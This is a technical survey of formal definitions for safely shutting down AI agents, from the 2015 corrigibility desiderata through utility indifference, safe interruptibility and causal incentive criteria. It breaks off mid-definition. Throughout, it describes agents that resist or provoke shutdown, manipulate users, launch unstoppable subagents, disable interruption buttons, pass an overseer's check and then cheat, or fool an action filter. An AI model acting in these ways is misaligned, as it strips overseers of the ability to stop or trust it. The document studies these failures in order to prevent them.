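# Formal criteria for safe shutdown: later definitions compared with the 2015 desiderata

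## The shutdown problem and the five desiderata of 2015

Formal criteria for safe shutdown are mathematical definitions of the properties an artificial agent must have for people to be able to stop it safely. They come from work on the shutdown problem, which asks how to build an agent that stops on request, leaves people free to make the request or not, and still does useful work until then. Much of that work starts from five conditions in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which calls an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. Later authors have proposed other criteria to supplement or replace the five conditions. For example, a learner should end up behaving as if nobody had ever interrupted it, or an agent should not care how long it runs. These criteria overlap, but an agent can satisfy one and badly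 fail another.

The shutdown problem arises because an agent can usually achieve more of its goal by staying on, so a good enough planner has reason to avoid shutdown even if survival is not part of its goal. Soares and colleagues took this to hold for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how widely it holds, because staying on may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with another, such as respecting people's preferences. Whether the agent has reason to resist shutdown therefore depends on all its goals and their weights. This is a fair objection to confident predictions of resistance, but it doesn't settle what criteria an agent would have to meet to count as safe.

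Programmers also cannot solve the problem just by writing a shutdown routine into the code. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, explains why. Suppose a program searches for ways to make paperclips, can rewrite itself, and correctly models how the shutdown routine would affect future paperclip production. Its search will then find that deleting the routine is one useful option, so the program's goal itself has to favour keeping the routine.

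### Basic terms and a running example

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) imagine a highly competent chat assistant trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Some users are glad of the conversation, but others would be better off without it. The assistant can shape the conversation to keep the user from telling it to stop. If the user does so anyway, the assistant can open a new chat window and continue.

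A utility function gives every outcome a number, here the minutes of conversation. Since outcomes are uncertain, an agent compares its options by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes, for instance "do not manipulate the user, and stop if told to". The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility by the agent's own utility function, and the user may well hate it.

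A causal diagram shows the variables of a situation as nodes, with an arrow from one node to another where the first directly affects the second. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a version for studying AI systems called the causal influence diagram, in which some nodes are decisions, some are utilities and the rest are other facts about the world. Each node except a decision has a function that determines its value from the nodes with arrows into it and some random noise. The agent's policy supplies the function for a decision node.

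H denotes the user's request, and H = 0 means "shut down". The expression do(H = 0) replaces the function that normally determines the request with the constant 0. Everything upstream of the request stays as it was, and everything downstream responds to the new value. This differs from looking only at conversations in which the user happened to request shutdown. If the assistant flatters so well that only the most irritable users ever tell it to stop, those conversations include only irritable users. In contrast, do(H = 0) covers what the assistant does when any user tells it to stop, including contented users who otherwise never would.

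### Two lists in one paper

Soares and colleagues gave two lists of requirements, and later work does not always make clear which of them it is using. The informal one comes first and describes corrigibility in general. An agent is corrigible if it accepts many forms of outside correction, and this includes at least the following:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
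2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

The formal desiderata are stated for a small model with three steps. The agent takes a first action, a1. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent learns which from an observation, o. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2. It chooses both actions to maximise the expected value of a utility function U(a1, o, a2), and it chooses a1 taking into account how it will choose a2. For the chat assistant, a1 is how it opens the conversation, the press is the user's instruction to stop, and a2 is stopping or carrying on.

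The programmers begin with two simpler utility functions. U_N describes the normal task. It is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and they do not trust it, which is why they want a button at all. U_S rewards shutting down. The puzzle is to combine the two into a single U that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
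3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause the press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Only the informal list includes repairing a broken button and a general ban on deception. The five formal desiderata rule out lies that serve to prevent or cause a button press, but not lies told for any other purpose. The informal list, unlike the formal desiderata, does not prohibit an agent from provoking its own shutdown or require it to do its job well.

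The labels in later papers make the two lists easy to confuse. Thorstad numbers the informal requirements S1 to S4, while Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, numbers the formal desiderata S1 to S5. "S2" therefore means non-deception in Thorstad's paper and not preventing the button press in Nayebi's. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, works from the formal five, and Carey and Everitt compare their own definition mainly with the informal four. A shorter version, which Thorstad takes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, doesn't mention subagents. It requires that the agent shut down when someone presses the button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

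All five formal desiderata concern the agent's incentives, and none prohibits particular actions. One could instead keep U_N and add penalties for deceiving the programmers, blocking the button, building agents without buttons, and so on. But an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers would have a reason to search for some exotic way of influencing them that the definition of "deception" fails to cover. Soares and colleagues thought it a mistake to run such a search at all, even if they expected it to find nothing. They compared the penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to stop its heating coil from burning the bread.

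### Why a simple combination fails

The obvious way to combine the two functions is to let U equal U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose U_S assigns a fixed value to shutting down and a lower value to anything else. An agent that maximises only U_S will shut down whatever that fixed value is, but the value matters a great deal once the agent compares outcomes where the button is pressed with outcomes where it isn't.

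Some invented figures for the chat assistant show how. A plain opening leads to 60 minutes of talk if the user does not stop it, and the user stops it half the time. A clinging opening, in which the assistant pleads with the user to stay, wastes five minutes but cuts the chance of a stop to 10%. A provoking opening also wastes five minutes and raises the chance to 90%. The expected utilities depend on what the assistant earns by shutting down:

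| Payoff for shutting down | Plain | Clinging | Provoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 50.5 | 14.5 |
| 60 | 60 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| 200 | 130 | 69.5 | 185.5 |

If the payoff for shutdown is low, the assistant resists being stopped, and if it is high, the assistant provokes the user into stopping it. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems arise in general. Their Theorem 1 shows that if some costly action lowers the probability of a button press, there is a payoff below which the agent will take that action, violating desideratum 2. Theorem 2 shows that if some costly action raises that probability, there is a payoff above which the agent will take it, violating desideratum 3. They considered the second case potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get people to press it.

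In this example, the plain opening is the best choice for any payoff between 48.75 and 61.25. If manipulation took one minute instead of five, the range would shrink to between 57.75 and 60.25. The less time manipulation takes, the more closely the designer has to match the payoff to the value of not being stopped, which is 60 here.

When an agent's reward depends on an event it can influence, the agent may have a reason to influence it, whether or not the event involves an off switch. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. If the robot is rewarded only for assessing ages, or only for serving drinks to people with wristbands, it does that task correctly. If it is rewarded for the sum of the two, it gives everyone a wristband,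 because wristbands lead to drink sales.

### Utility indifference

In the three-step example the designer could just set the payoff to 60. A real designer does not know that figure in advance, and it will not stay put. If the agent wins a lottery, continuing becomes worth more than stopping, and the incentive to resist comes back. Stuart Armstrong, one of the four authors of the 2015 paper, had proposed a way to keep the two branches level: utility indifference, a design that pays the agent a compensating term so that it expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. In the three-step model it looks like this:

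- without a press, U = U_N(a1, o, a2)
- with a press, U = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1)

where the correction term is

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

and E[ · | · ; a1] stands for the expected value under the stated condition, given that the agent has taken the action a1. The first half of f is a bonus. It repays the agent for everything it would have earned had nobody pressed the button, so it has nothing to gain by preventing a press. The second half takes away what the agent expects to earn from U_S, so it has nothing to gain by causing one.

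Much of this works. When the agent chooses a2, f(a1) is already fixed, and adding a constant to a utility function does not change which action is best. An agent that observes a press therefore acts exactly as a U_S-maximiser would, and shuts down (Theorem 3). When the agent chooses a1, the expected value of U for any action is E[U_N | no press; a1] whether or not the button is pressed, so the probability of a press does not affect the choice (Theorem 4). The chat assistant therefore scores the plain opening at 60 and each of the others at 55, whatever the probability of a stop, and chooses the plain opening.

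A consequence of the proof, stated as Theorem 5, is that until the agent makes its observation, it behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this "effective disbelief" and explain it with a bet. A gambler who is sure that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will a gambler who knows the coin could land heads but whose total winnings are fixed in advance if it does, because the bet affects those winnings only if the coin lands tails. An indifferent agent is like the second gambler, with a button press corresponding to heads.

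### The coin and the arm

Effective disbelief is harmless only if the button press gives the agent no information about the rest of the world. Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss. Under U_N, the agent gets a utility of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss or first build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails.

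If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The correction term then gives the branch with the press the same value of 10. Building the arm therefore doubles the agent's expected utility, so the agent builds it, even though the coin is still fair and the arm will switch the agent off half the time.

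This breaks desideratum 3. If the example is changed so that an arm already exists that presses the button on heads, the agent will remove the arm, which breaks desideratum 2. "Corrigibility" raises concerns about larger versions of both problems. An agent could take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown in all but the luckiest outcomes. An agent that cannot reach its button could commit itself to destructive acts whenever things go less than perfectly, so that people press the button. And if the programmers would tend to shut the agent down after some event that is very good news according to U_N, the agent has an incentive to change the programmers.

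The problem comes from conditioning on nobody pressing the button. Because the arm makes the button depend on the coin, the fact that nobody pressed it is evidence of how the coin landed. Under do(no press), an outside intervention keeps the button unpressed, so the coin still lands tails half the time and the arm adds nothing to the expected value of 5. Soares and colleagues suspected that this sort of counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, but left the details to future work.

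### The machinery nobody can stop

They were less hopeful about the second failure. Suppose an agent is about to start a construction project with heavy machinery and will write the software that runs the machines. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button. Theorem 6 implies that it will give up nothing to do so, not even a moment of computing time. According to the theorem, if one first action is better by some amount ε under U_N and another is better by some amount δ under U_S, the indifferent agent takes the first, however small ε is and however large δ is.

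In the chat example, suppose the assistant can launch a helper program that goes on messaging the user, and that making the helper stoppable would take one minute away from the conversation. Let U_S be 1 if everything stops and −1,000 if the helper keeps running. With a stoppable helper, the assistant expects 59 whether or not the button is pressed. With an unstoppable one, it expects 60 if the button is pressed, which is −1,000 plus a correction term of 60 + 1,000. The correction cancels the entire penalty, so the assistant scores higher by leaving the helper unstoppable.

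The moral, according to Arbital, is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". The minus sign in f removes the agent's interest in causing a press, but it also removes any interest in being able to shut down well. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's version of the method avoids this failure but still has the agent act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles. Nayebi concludes that indifference methods neutralise some shutdown incentives but secure neither honesty nor obedient subagents. However, Carey and Everitt found conditions under which an indifferent agent satisfies a weak form of their later criterion.

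Theorem 6 reflects a conflict between desiderata 4 and 5. A perfect U_N-maximiser would take the extra ε, since U_N places no value on keeping subagents stoppable. Read strictly, desideratum 5 therefore requires the choice that desideratum 4 forbids. "Corrigibility" asks what it could mean for an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour but "otherwise" maximise U_N, and how much time and effort the agent should devote to preserving it. Unlimited effort is not a satisfactory answer, because the agent might use its resources to check repeatedly that it can still shut down. The paper leaves the question open, so the exact content of both desiderata is also unsettled. A designer who claims to meet all five has to specify how much U_N the agent will give up to keep its subagents stoppable.

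### The shutdown diagram

In 2023 Carey and Everitt recast the problem as a causal diagram, the shutdown diagram, built around one chain:

D1 → H → D2 → S → U

D1 is the agent's first act, such as how the chat assistant steers the conversation. H is the human's request, and H = 0 asks for shutdown. D2 is the agent's response to the request. S records whether the agent and all its subagents have shut down, with S = 0 if they have. U is the human's utility, whereas in the 2015 paper it was the agent's. A particular case may include other variables, such as the user's private opinion of the conversation.

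The first addition to the 2015 model is a distinction between obeying and shutting down, which the diagram represents with separate nodes. In the simplest version of the 2015 model, shutdown was a property of the agent's last action. Once the model included successor agents, U_S also had to depend on the first action, to account for whether the agent had built something unstoppable. In the diagram, an assistant can sincerely choose to stop at D2 while S stays at 1, because the helper it launched at D1 does not obey. A robot can also be shut down without obeying if someone pulls its plug, in which case H fixes S whatever the robot decides at D2.

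The other addition is a node for the human's utility, U. The 2015 model contains U_N, the programmers' fallible description of what they want, and U_S, but no variable for how the human actually fares. It can represent an agent steering towards the button or away from it, but not whether a shutdown at that moment would do the human good or harm. The new node is mainly a tool for analysis, since a designer who could write U down exactly would have much less need of a stop button, as Carey and Everitt acknowledge.

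The diagram also suits criteria that apply to any policy, such as "the agent shuts down with probability one under do(H = 0)". A tester can check this criterion without knowing the agent's goals. The 2015 desiderata, by contrast, constrain a utility function, so they apply directly only to agents that maximise one.

### Eight failures

Together, the two models and the two lists suggest eight ways shutdown can go wrong. The right-hand column gives the formal desideratum that addresses each one.

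| Failure | What happens | Desideratum |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored request | The human requests shutdown and the agent carries on. | 1 |
| Blocked request | The agent stops the human from making the request, or stops the request from arriving. | 2 |
| Misled overseer | The agent deceives the human or leaves them uninformed, so that they do not make a request they would otherwise have made. | 2, in part |
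| Self-caused shutdown | The agent presses its own button or induces the human to press it. | 3 |
| Surviving subagents | The agent stops, but programs or agents that it created keep running. | 4 |
| Neglected switch | The agent lets the shutdown mechanism break, or leaves it broken, because upkeep costs something. | 4, in part |
| Costly shutdown | Stopping the agent does so much harm that the human has good reason not to ask for it. | None |
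| Useless agent | The agent is safe only because it does little or nothing. | 5 |

Fixing one of these failures can cause another, as Hudson shows with a small grid example. An agent must reach a target tile, and on the way it crosses a tile that may randomly trigger a shutdown request. A button off the direct path disables such requests. An agent rewarded only for reaching the target walks straight there and ignores any request. If the designer penalises refusal, the agent first detours to the button to block requests. If the designer instead rewards accepting shutdown, the agent loops back over the tile to trigger requests that would not otherwise have come, causing its own shutdown.

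Two rows are marked "in part". Desideratum 2 covers an agent that misleads its overseer to avoid the button. It does not cover an indifferent agent whose overseer never learns what it is doing because the agent had no reason to mention it. Desideratum 4 covers a switch that stops working when the agent rewrites its own code or hands its work to a successor. Only the informal list requires the agent to do anything if a wire in the button corrodes. Not everyone counts self-caused shutdown as a failure. Thorstad drops the ban on it because an agent on course for catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown, and *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes a shutdown goal as a failsafe.

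Harmful shutdown is the only failure that neither 2015 list addresses. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent can obey every request, keep the human well informed and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If the chat assistant has taken over a user's medication reminders and nobody else knows the schedule, the user may understand the situation fully and reasonably never tell it to stop. Soares and colleagues recognized that an abrupt stop can do damage. Machines that halt as soon as a signal arrives may endanger people nearby, and an agent that first dismantles what it has built may have to keep parts of itself running for hours or days. But they left these problems to U_S, the function that defines a good shutdown, and took U_S as given while admitting that this was unrealistic.

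## Safe interruptibility: learning as if interruptions did not happen

The 2015 desiderata concern an agent that starts with a utility function and plans with it. Many agents instead learn by trial and error, and such an agent may learn from being interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) aims to prevent it from learning to avoid or seek interruptions. The paper's criterion, safe interruptibility, requires the agent's behaviour to converge to what would be best if it were never interrupted again.

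Orseau and Armstrong work in reinforcement learning, where an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward overall. A reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have written a correct reward function, and people interrupt the agent because it is still learning and makes mistakes. Soares and colleagues, by contrast, wanted a shutdown button because the designers may have got the goal itself wrong.

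### A robot in the rain

A warehouse robot can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns it nothing. If we ignore the walk outside, which also earns nothing, the outdoor job is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, less than sorting. A robot that learns from these interruptions will stay inside, even though its designers wanted it to bring the boxes in.

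One could delete the interrupted trips from the robot's experience, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, if this removes every rainy trip, the robot learns that it never rains.

They instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, as if the robot had decided for itself to stop. An interruption scheme has three parts:

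- The trigger, I, takes the history of actions and observations so far and returns a number between 0 and 1. It might return 1 when the robot reaches the edge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a signal by remote control.
- The sequence θ_t, also between 0 and 1, limits how often the trigger works. At time t an interruption begins with probability θ_t × I.
- The interruption policy, π^INT, chooses the agent's actions during an interruption, for example by stopping all movement.

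The interruption operator turns the agent's own policy π into an interruptible one. After a history h, the probability of an action a becomes

INT_θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t I(h) π^INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a | h)

If I is 1 and θ_t is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy 90% of the time and its own policy the other 10%. Both I and θ are part of the agent's design. They describe what happens after a person presses the button, not how likely the person is to press it, so when θ is below 1, pressing the button sometimes has no effect.

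### The definition

Let h_t be the history up to time t of an agent that people have been interrupting. Suppose the interruptions now stop for good. V^π(h_t) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows its own policy, and V*(h_t) is what it could expect from the best possible policy. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every trigger and every interruption policy, there is some sequence θ_t that rises to 1 and for which

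V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability one. This is the strong form. In the weak form only the average of the gap over time has to shrink to zero, so the agent may still do badly now and then, provided that it does so ever more rarely.

An agent can earn as much as possible under interruptions and still fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong show this with an example that has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to the second state for a reward of 1. In the second it can earn 1 again, but an interruption there forces an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, moving is best and is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays in the first state, where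 nobody interrupts it, and always falls 0.2 short of the best uninterrupted policy.

### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa does not

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each action the agent observes the reward r and the next state s′, and updates the entry with a learning rate α:

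Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)]

Interruptions leave no lasting mark on this table, for the following reasons:

1. An interruption changes which action the agent takes but not what the action leads to. A robot that has to stand still learns what standing still leads to, and that is the same with or without interruptions.
2. The update values the next state by the best action available there (the "max" term), even if an interruption then forces a worse one.
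3. The entries therefore converge to the correct values for the uninterrupted task, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.
4. As the agent explores less and less, it settles on the actions with the highest entries, which make up the best uninterrupted policy.

In the two-state example, a Q-learning agent assigns a value of 2 to moving and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 to staying put for one step, however often people interrupt it, so it moves.

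Sarsa, another standard algorithm, replaces the "max" term with Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. If an interruption forces a′, the poor value of the forced action feeds into the entry for the previous step. Sarsa therefore learns how good its policy is with the interruptions included, and in the two-state example it learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change in a variant called Safe-Sarsa, where the agent draws a′ for the update from its own policy even when the override makes it do something else. They prove that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa satisfy the strong form of the definition and that ordinary Sarsa fails even the weak one.

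### A button that sometimes fails

Both positive results require the agent to explore enough. If an override always takes effect in some state, the agent never learns what its other actions would do there. So θ must stay below 1 during learning but approach 1 over time. The agent's rate of random exploration, ε, must fall to zero, but slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

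One suitable pair of schedules is ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n, where n counts the visits to a state and the constants c and c′ lie between 0 and 1. With m actions available, the chance of trying any given action on the nth visit is then at least ε(1 − θ)/m = cc′/(mn). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent is guaranteed to try each action infinitely often. If ε and 1 − θ both shrank like 1/n, the corresponding sum would be finite and this argument would fail.

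Another pair, ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, depends on time alone. With c′ = 1, the override still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps, and nearly 5% after a billion. A smaller c′ makes the override more reliable but slows exploration. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa also assume finitely many states, each reachable from every other, so the agent can recover from any mistake. But people want a stop button in large part to prevent irreversible mistakes, and Orseau and Armstrong list this among its uses.

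### Ideal agents

To drop that assumption, Orseau and Armstrong turned to idealised agents that no computer could run. They wanted a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because it lowers the agent's expected reward. The best-known ideal agent, AIXI, plans by weighing every computable environment, but without extra exploration its behaviour need not approach the optimum even in the weak sense. They therefore chose an agent designed by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. It goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments, picks the first one that fits everything it has seen, and acts optimally for that environment. It also occasionally acts at random, in bursts that grow longer over time.

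"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that a slightly modified version of the original agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense. If the agent has settled on a wrong model that makes it act badly, some sequence of actions would expose the error. Eventually the agent completes that sequence while exploring, without being interrupted, and discards the model. The original agent explored so rarely that θ could rise only as 1 − 1/log(log t), so the button would still fail 38% of the time after a million steps. With more frequent exploration, θ can rise faster, as 1 − 1/log t.

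The theorem refutes the claim that intelligence by itself produces resistance to being interrupted, but it covers only an agent whose models leave out the override. Those models describe how the world responds to the agent's actions, whereas the override operates inside the agent, between its choice and its action. The agent therefore never plans for choosing one action and taking another. A capable system that understood its own hardware might well plan for that.

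### Tests in small worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an early test of safe interruptibility. A simulated robot walks across a small grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. Its path runs through a corridor with a tile that, half the time, freezes it until the episode ends after 100 steps. If the robot first makes a detour over a button, the tile no longer interrupts it, so the detour earns the most reward on average. A separate score, hidden from the robot, counts only the episodes without an interruption, and the detour lowers that score because it adds steps.

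Leike and colleagues trained two agents based on neural networks. A2C learned to press the button and disable the interruption, while Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions and left the button alone. Rainbow's good behaviour depended on a small change to its code, which made it record "up" when the tile replaced the agent's choice of "left" with "up". If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that going left from that tile often leads nowhere, and it would have treated the interruption as part of the task.

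Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether a learner is on-policy or off-policy does not predict how it treats interruptions. An on-policy learner learns about the policy it is following, while an off-policy learner can learn about one policy while following another. The A2C and Rainbow results seemed to fit this distinction, since A2C is on-policy and Rainbow, as configured for the test, is off-policy. But Safe-Sarsa was already an exception, because it learns on-policy and still ignores interruptions. Langlois and Everitt argue that a learner's treatment of interruptions depends on the objective that its estimates satisfy in the limit.

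In their model, the executed action can depend on the agent's whole policy, not just its current state, so an overseer can inspect what the agent would do in other states and intervene on that basis. They tested four learners on a task where the agent chooses between working in a simulation and working in reality. Doing the job honestly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function adds 1 in either setting. If the agent picks reality, the overseer first checks how its policy behaves in the simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the overseer aborts the real job and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

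| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa (like Safe-Sarsa) | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa (like ordinary Sarsa) | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 3 |

Each learner arrived at the same policy in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa were always caught by the supervisor's check. Empirical Sarsa allows for later interventions, though not for one that affects its current action, so it avoided the supervised task. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward, produced an agent that behaved well in the test and cheated afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that the learners with the worst scores may be the best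 to have, because the overseer can see from their failures that the reward function has a flaw.

Langlois and Everitt reran the off-switch test on the same four learners. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa mostly left it alone. Virtual Sarsa was less steady, with individual runs alternating between disabling the switch and leaving it alone, which they attributed to the fixed learning rate.

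They also tested the learners in a second gridworld, where the agent can drink whisky for a small reward but then moves at random. The two learners that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that had disabled it did not. A learner that ignores changes to its actions does so whether the changes come from a supervisor or from damage it has done to itself. A designer can get both cases right by treating the effects of whisky as part of the environment and the supervisor's interruptions as overrides, but someone has to classify each case correctly beforehand.

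### Several learners at once

The definition runs into a different problem when several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often takes over from his car to brake, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind him. Bob's car learns to tailgate because this keeps Adam from braking, even though it gets a small penalty for driving too close. When it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he can't. Nobody interrupted Bob's car, so it learned this behavior entirely from the interruptions to Adam's car.

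Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm does not solve this. The single-agent definition compares a learner with the optimal policy, but the best policy for one car depends on what the other does, and there is often no guarantee that the two will settle into any stable pattern. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore drop optimality and look at individual learning steps. Their criterion, dynamic safe interruptibility, has two conditions:

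1. There is a sequence θ_t that rises to 1 while the agents still try every joint action in every state infinitely often.
2. Given the agents' current tables, the state and the action, the probability of each possible update to a table does not depend on θ.

Q-learning over joint actions meets the second condition because each agent records everyone's actions and can attribute a result to the right combination, but agents that record only their own actions fail it. Suppose two agents each receive a reward of 1 if they choose the same option, 0 or 1, and nothing otherwise. The second agent currently prefers option 1, and interruptions also force it to choose 1. It then chooses 0 only by exploring when it is not interrupted, which happens with probability (1 − θ)ε/2. The first agent therefore rarely gets a reward for choosing 0, and it cannot detect that interruptions are part of the reason.

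The remedy is to tell every agent when any agent has been interrupted and to discard those steps. Orseau and Armstrong warned against a similar deletion, but here the override happens before the outcome and does not depend on it, so the remaining steps still fairly represent what each action leads to. In the warehouse, by contrast, deleting the rainy trips leaves only the dry ones.

The new criterion is weaker than the old one. It guarantees that interruptions don't distort individual learning steps, but they can still push the agents towards some states more than others and so affect which of several stable patterns the agents end up in. El Mhamdi and colleagues also recognise that interruptions affect learning again when an agent chooses its actions by predicting what the others will do. It is hard for a car to drive in traffic without such predictions.

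### Comparison with the desiderata

MIRI, with which Armstrong was associated, described interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one part of corrigibility. It addresses interventions that change an agent's behaviour, whereas the earlier idea of utility indifference dealt with changes to its goals.

Safe interruptibility does not require the first desideratum, that the agent have an incentive to shut down when asked. In the shutdown diagram, the override replaces the agent's response D2 with the interruption policy, so the agent obeys because its designers built it that way. This assumption is reasonable for a robot whose motors the operator controls, but it excludes the problem Arbital described, in which a program rewrites the routine meant to stop it.

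"Neither seek nor avoid" corresponds to desiderata 2 and 3, and on both the override improves on the 2015 version of utility indifference. The indifferent agent built an arm that would switch the agent off whenever the coin landed tails. A safely interruptible agent has to do well in the world as it would be without interruptions, where the arm gains it nothing. If the designers instead deleted every interrupted episode from the agent's experience, only the episodes with heads would remain, and the arm would look useful again.

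However, the correspondence holds only for what an agent learns from being interrupted. Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safe because of how they update their estimates, which doesn't protect against an agent that plans from a model of its overseer. Such an agent could foresee its first interruption and work out how to prevent it. The evolved agent that passed the supervisor's check and then cheated did not plan in this way, but one would expect the same behaviour from an agent that did. Ordinary learners can also learn to attack the mechanism that restrains them. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter on its actions.

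The definition also applies only in the limit, and only to future reward. An agent that destroys the button used to interrupt it early in training, then does its job perfectly, satisfies the definition. So does an agent whose shortest route to the goal happens to run over a button that disables interruptions.

### Verdict on the eight failures

For the chat assistant, the effect of safe interruptibility depends on what counts as an interruption. If "stop" triggers the override, a safely interruptible assistant has no incentive to press users to stay just to prevent that command. But users also leave without saying anything, and that is part of the ordinary task. If pressing users to stay keeps them talking, the assistant will still learn to do it, and fewer users will say "stop" as a result.

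| Failure | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored request | Assumed away | The override imposes the stop, though it must sometimes fail during learning. |
| Blocked request | Excluded in part | In the limit the agent gives up no reward to block requests, but it may block them early on or as a by-product of its task. |
| Misled overseer | Excluded in part | The agent gains nothing by lying to avoid interruptions. It may still lie for other rewards, and need not volunteer information. |
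| Self-caused shutdown | Excluded in part | The same limits apply as for blocked requests. |
| Surviving subagents | Permitted | The override replaces the agent's own actions and does not reach programs it has already launched. |
| Neglected switch | Permitted | Looking after the switch earns no reward in a world without interruptions. |
| Costly shutdown | Permitted | The agent acts as if no interruption will come, so it does not prepare for one. |
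| Useless agent | Excluded in the limit | The agent must approach the best possible performance by its given reward function. |

Orseau and Armstrong recognised that a scheduled interruption can do harm if the agent does not prepare for it. If the operators switch a robot off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, they want it to put down whatever it is carrying first, so it has to expect the interruption. They thought this might need a completely different solution.

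## No incentive to control the request: causal definitions of incentive and intent

Safe interruptibility gives little protection against an agent that plans using a model of its overseer. Causal definitions of incentive apply directly to such agents. They use a diagram of how an agent's choices affect the world to identify the variables that the agent could benefit from influencing. An agent that has nothing to gain by influencing the shutdown request has no motive to prevent or provoke it.

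The central definition is the instrumental control incentive, which Everitt and colleagues introduced in "Agent Incentives". An agent has this incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to its own utility.

### The definition and its graphical test

One example is a recommender system that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for each click. Its designers want it to choose posts that suit the user's interests, not to manipulate the user into clicking more predictably. Suppose, with invented figures, that balanced posts don't change the user's opinions and get 6 clicks, while inflammatory posts polarise the user and get 9. If the user read the inflammatory posts but kept their old opinions, they would click only 4 times. The recommender therefore earns the most reward from inflammatory posts, but only because they change the user's opinions.

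The same comparison works for any variable X. Let R be the agent's utility, since U already stands for the human's. Let R(X_d) be the utility the agent would get if it acted exactly as it does, but X took the value it would have had under some decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

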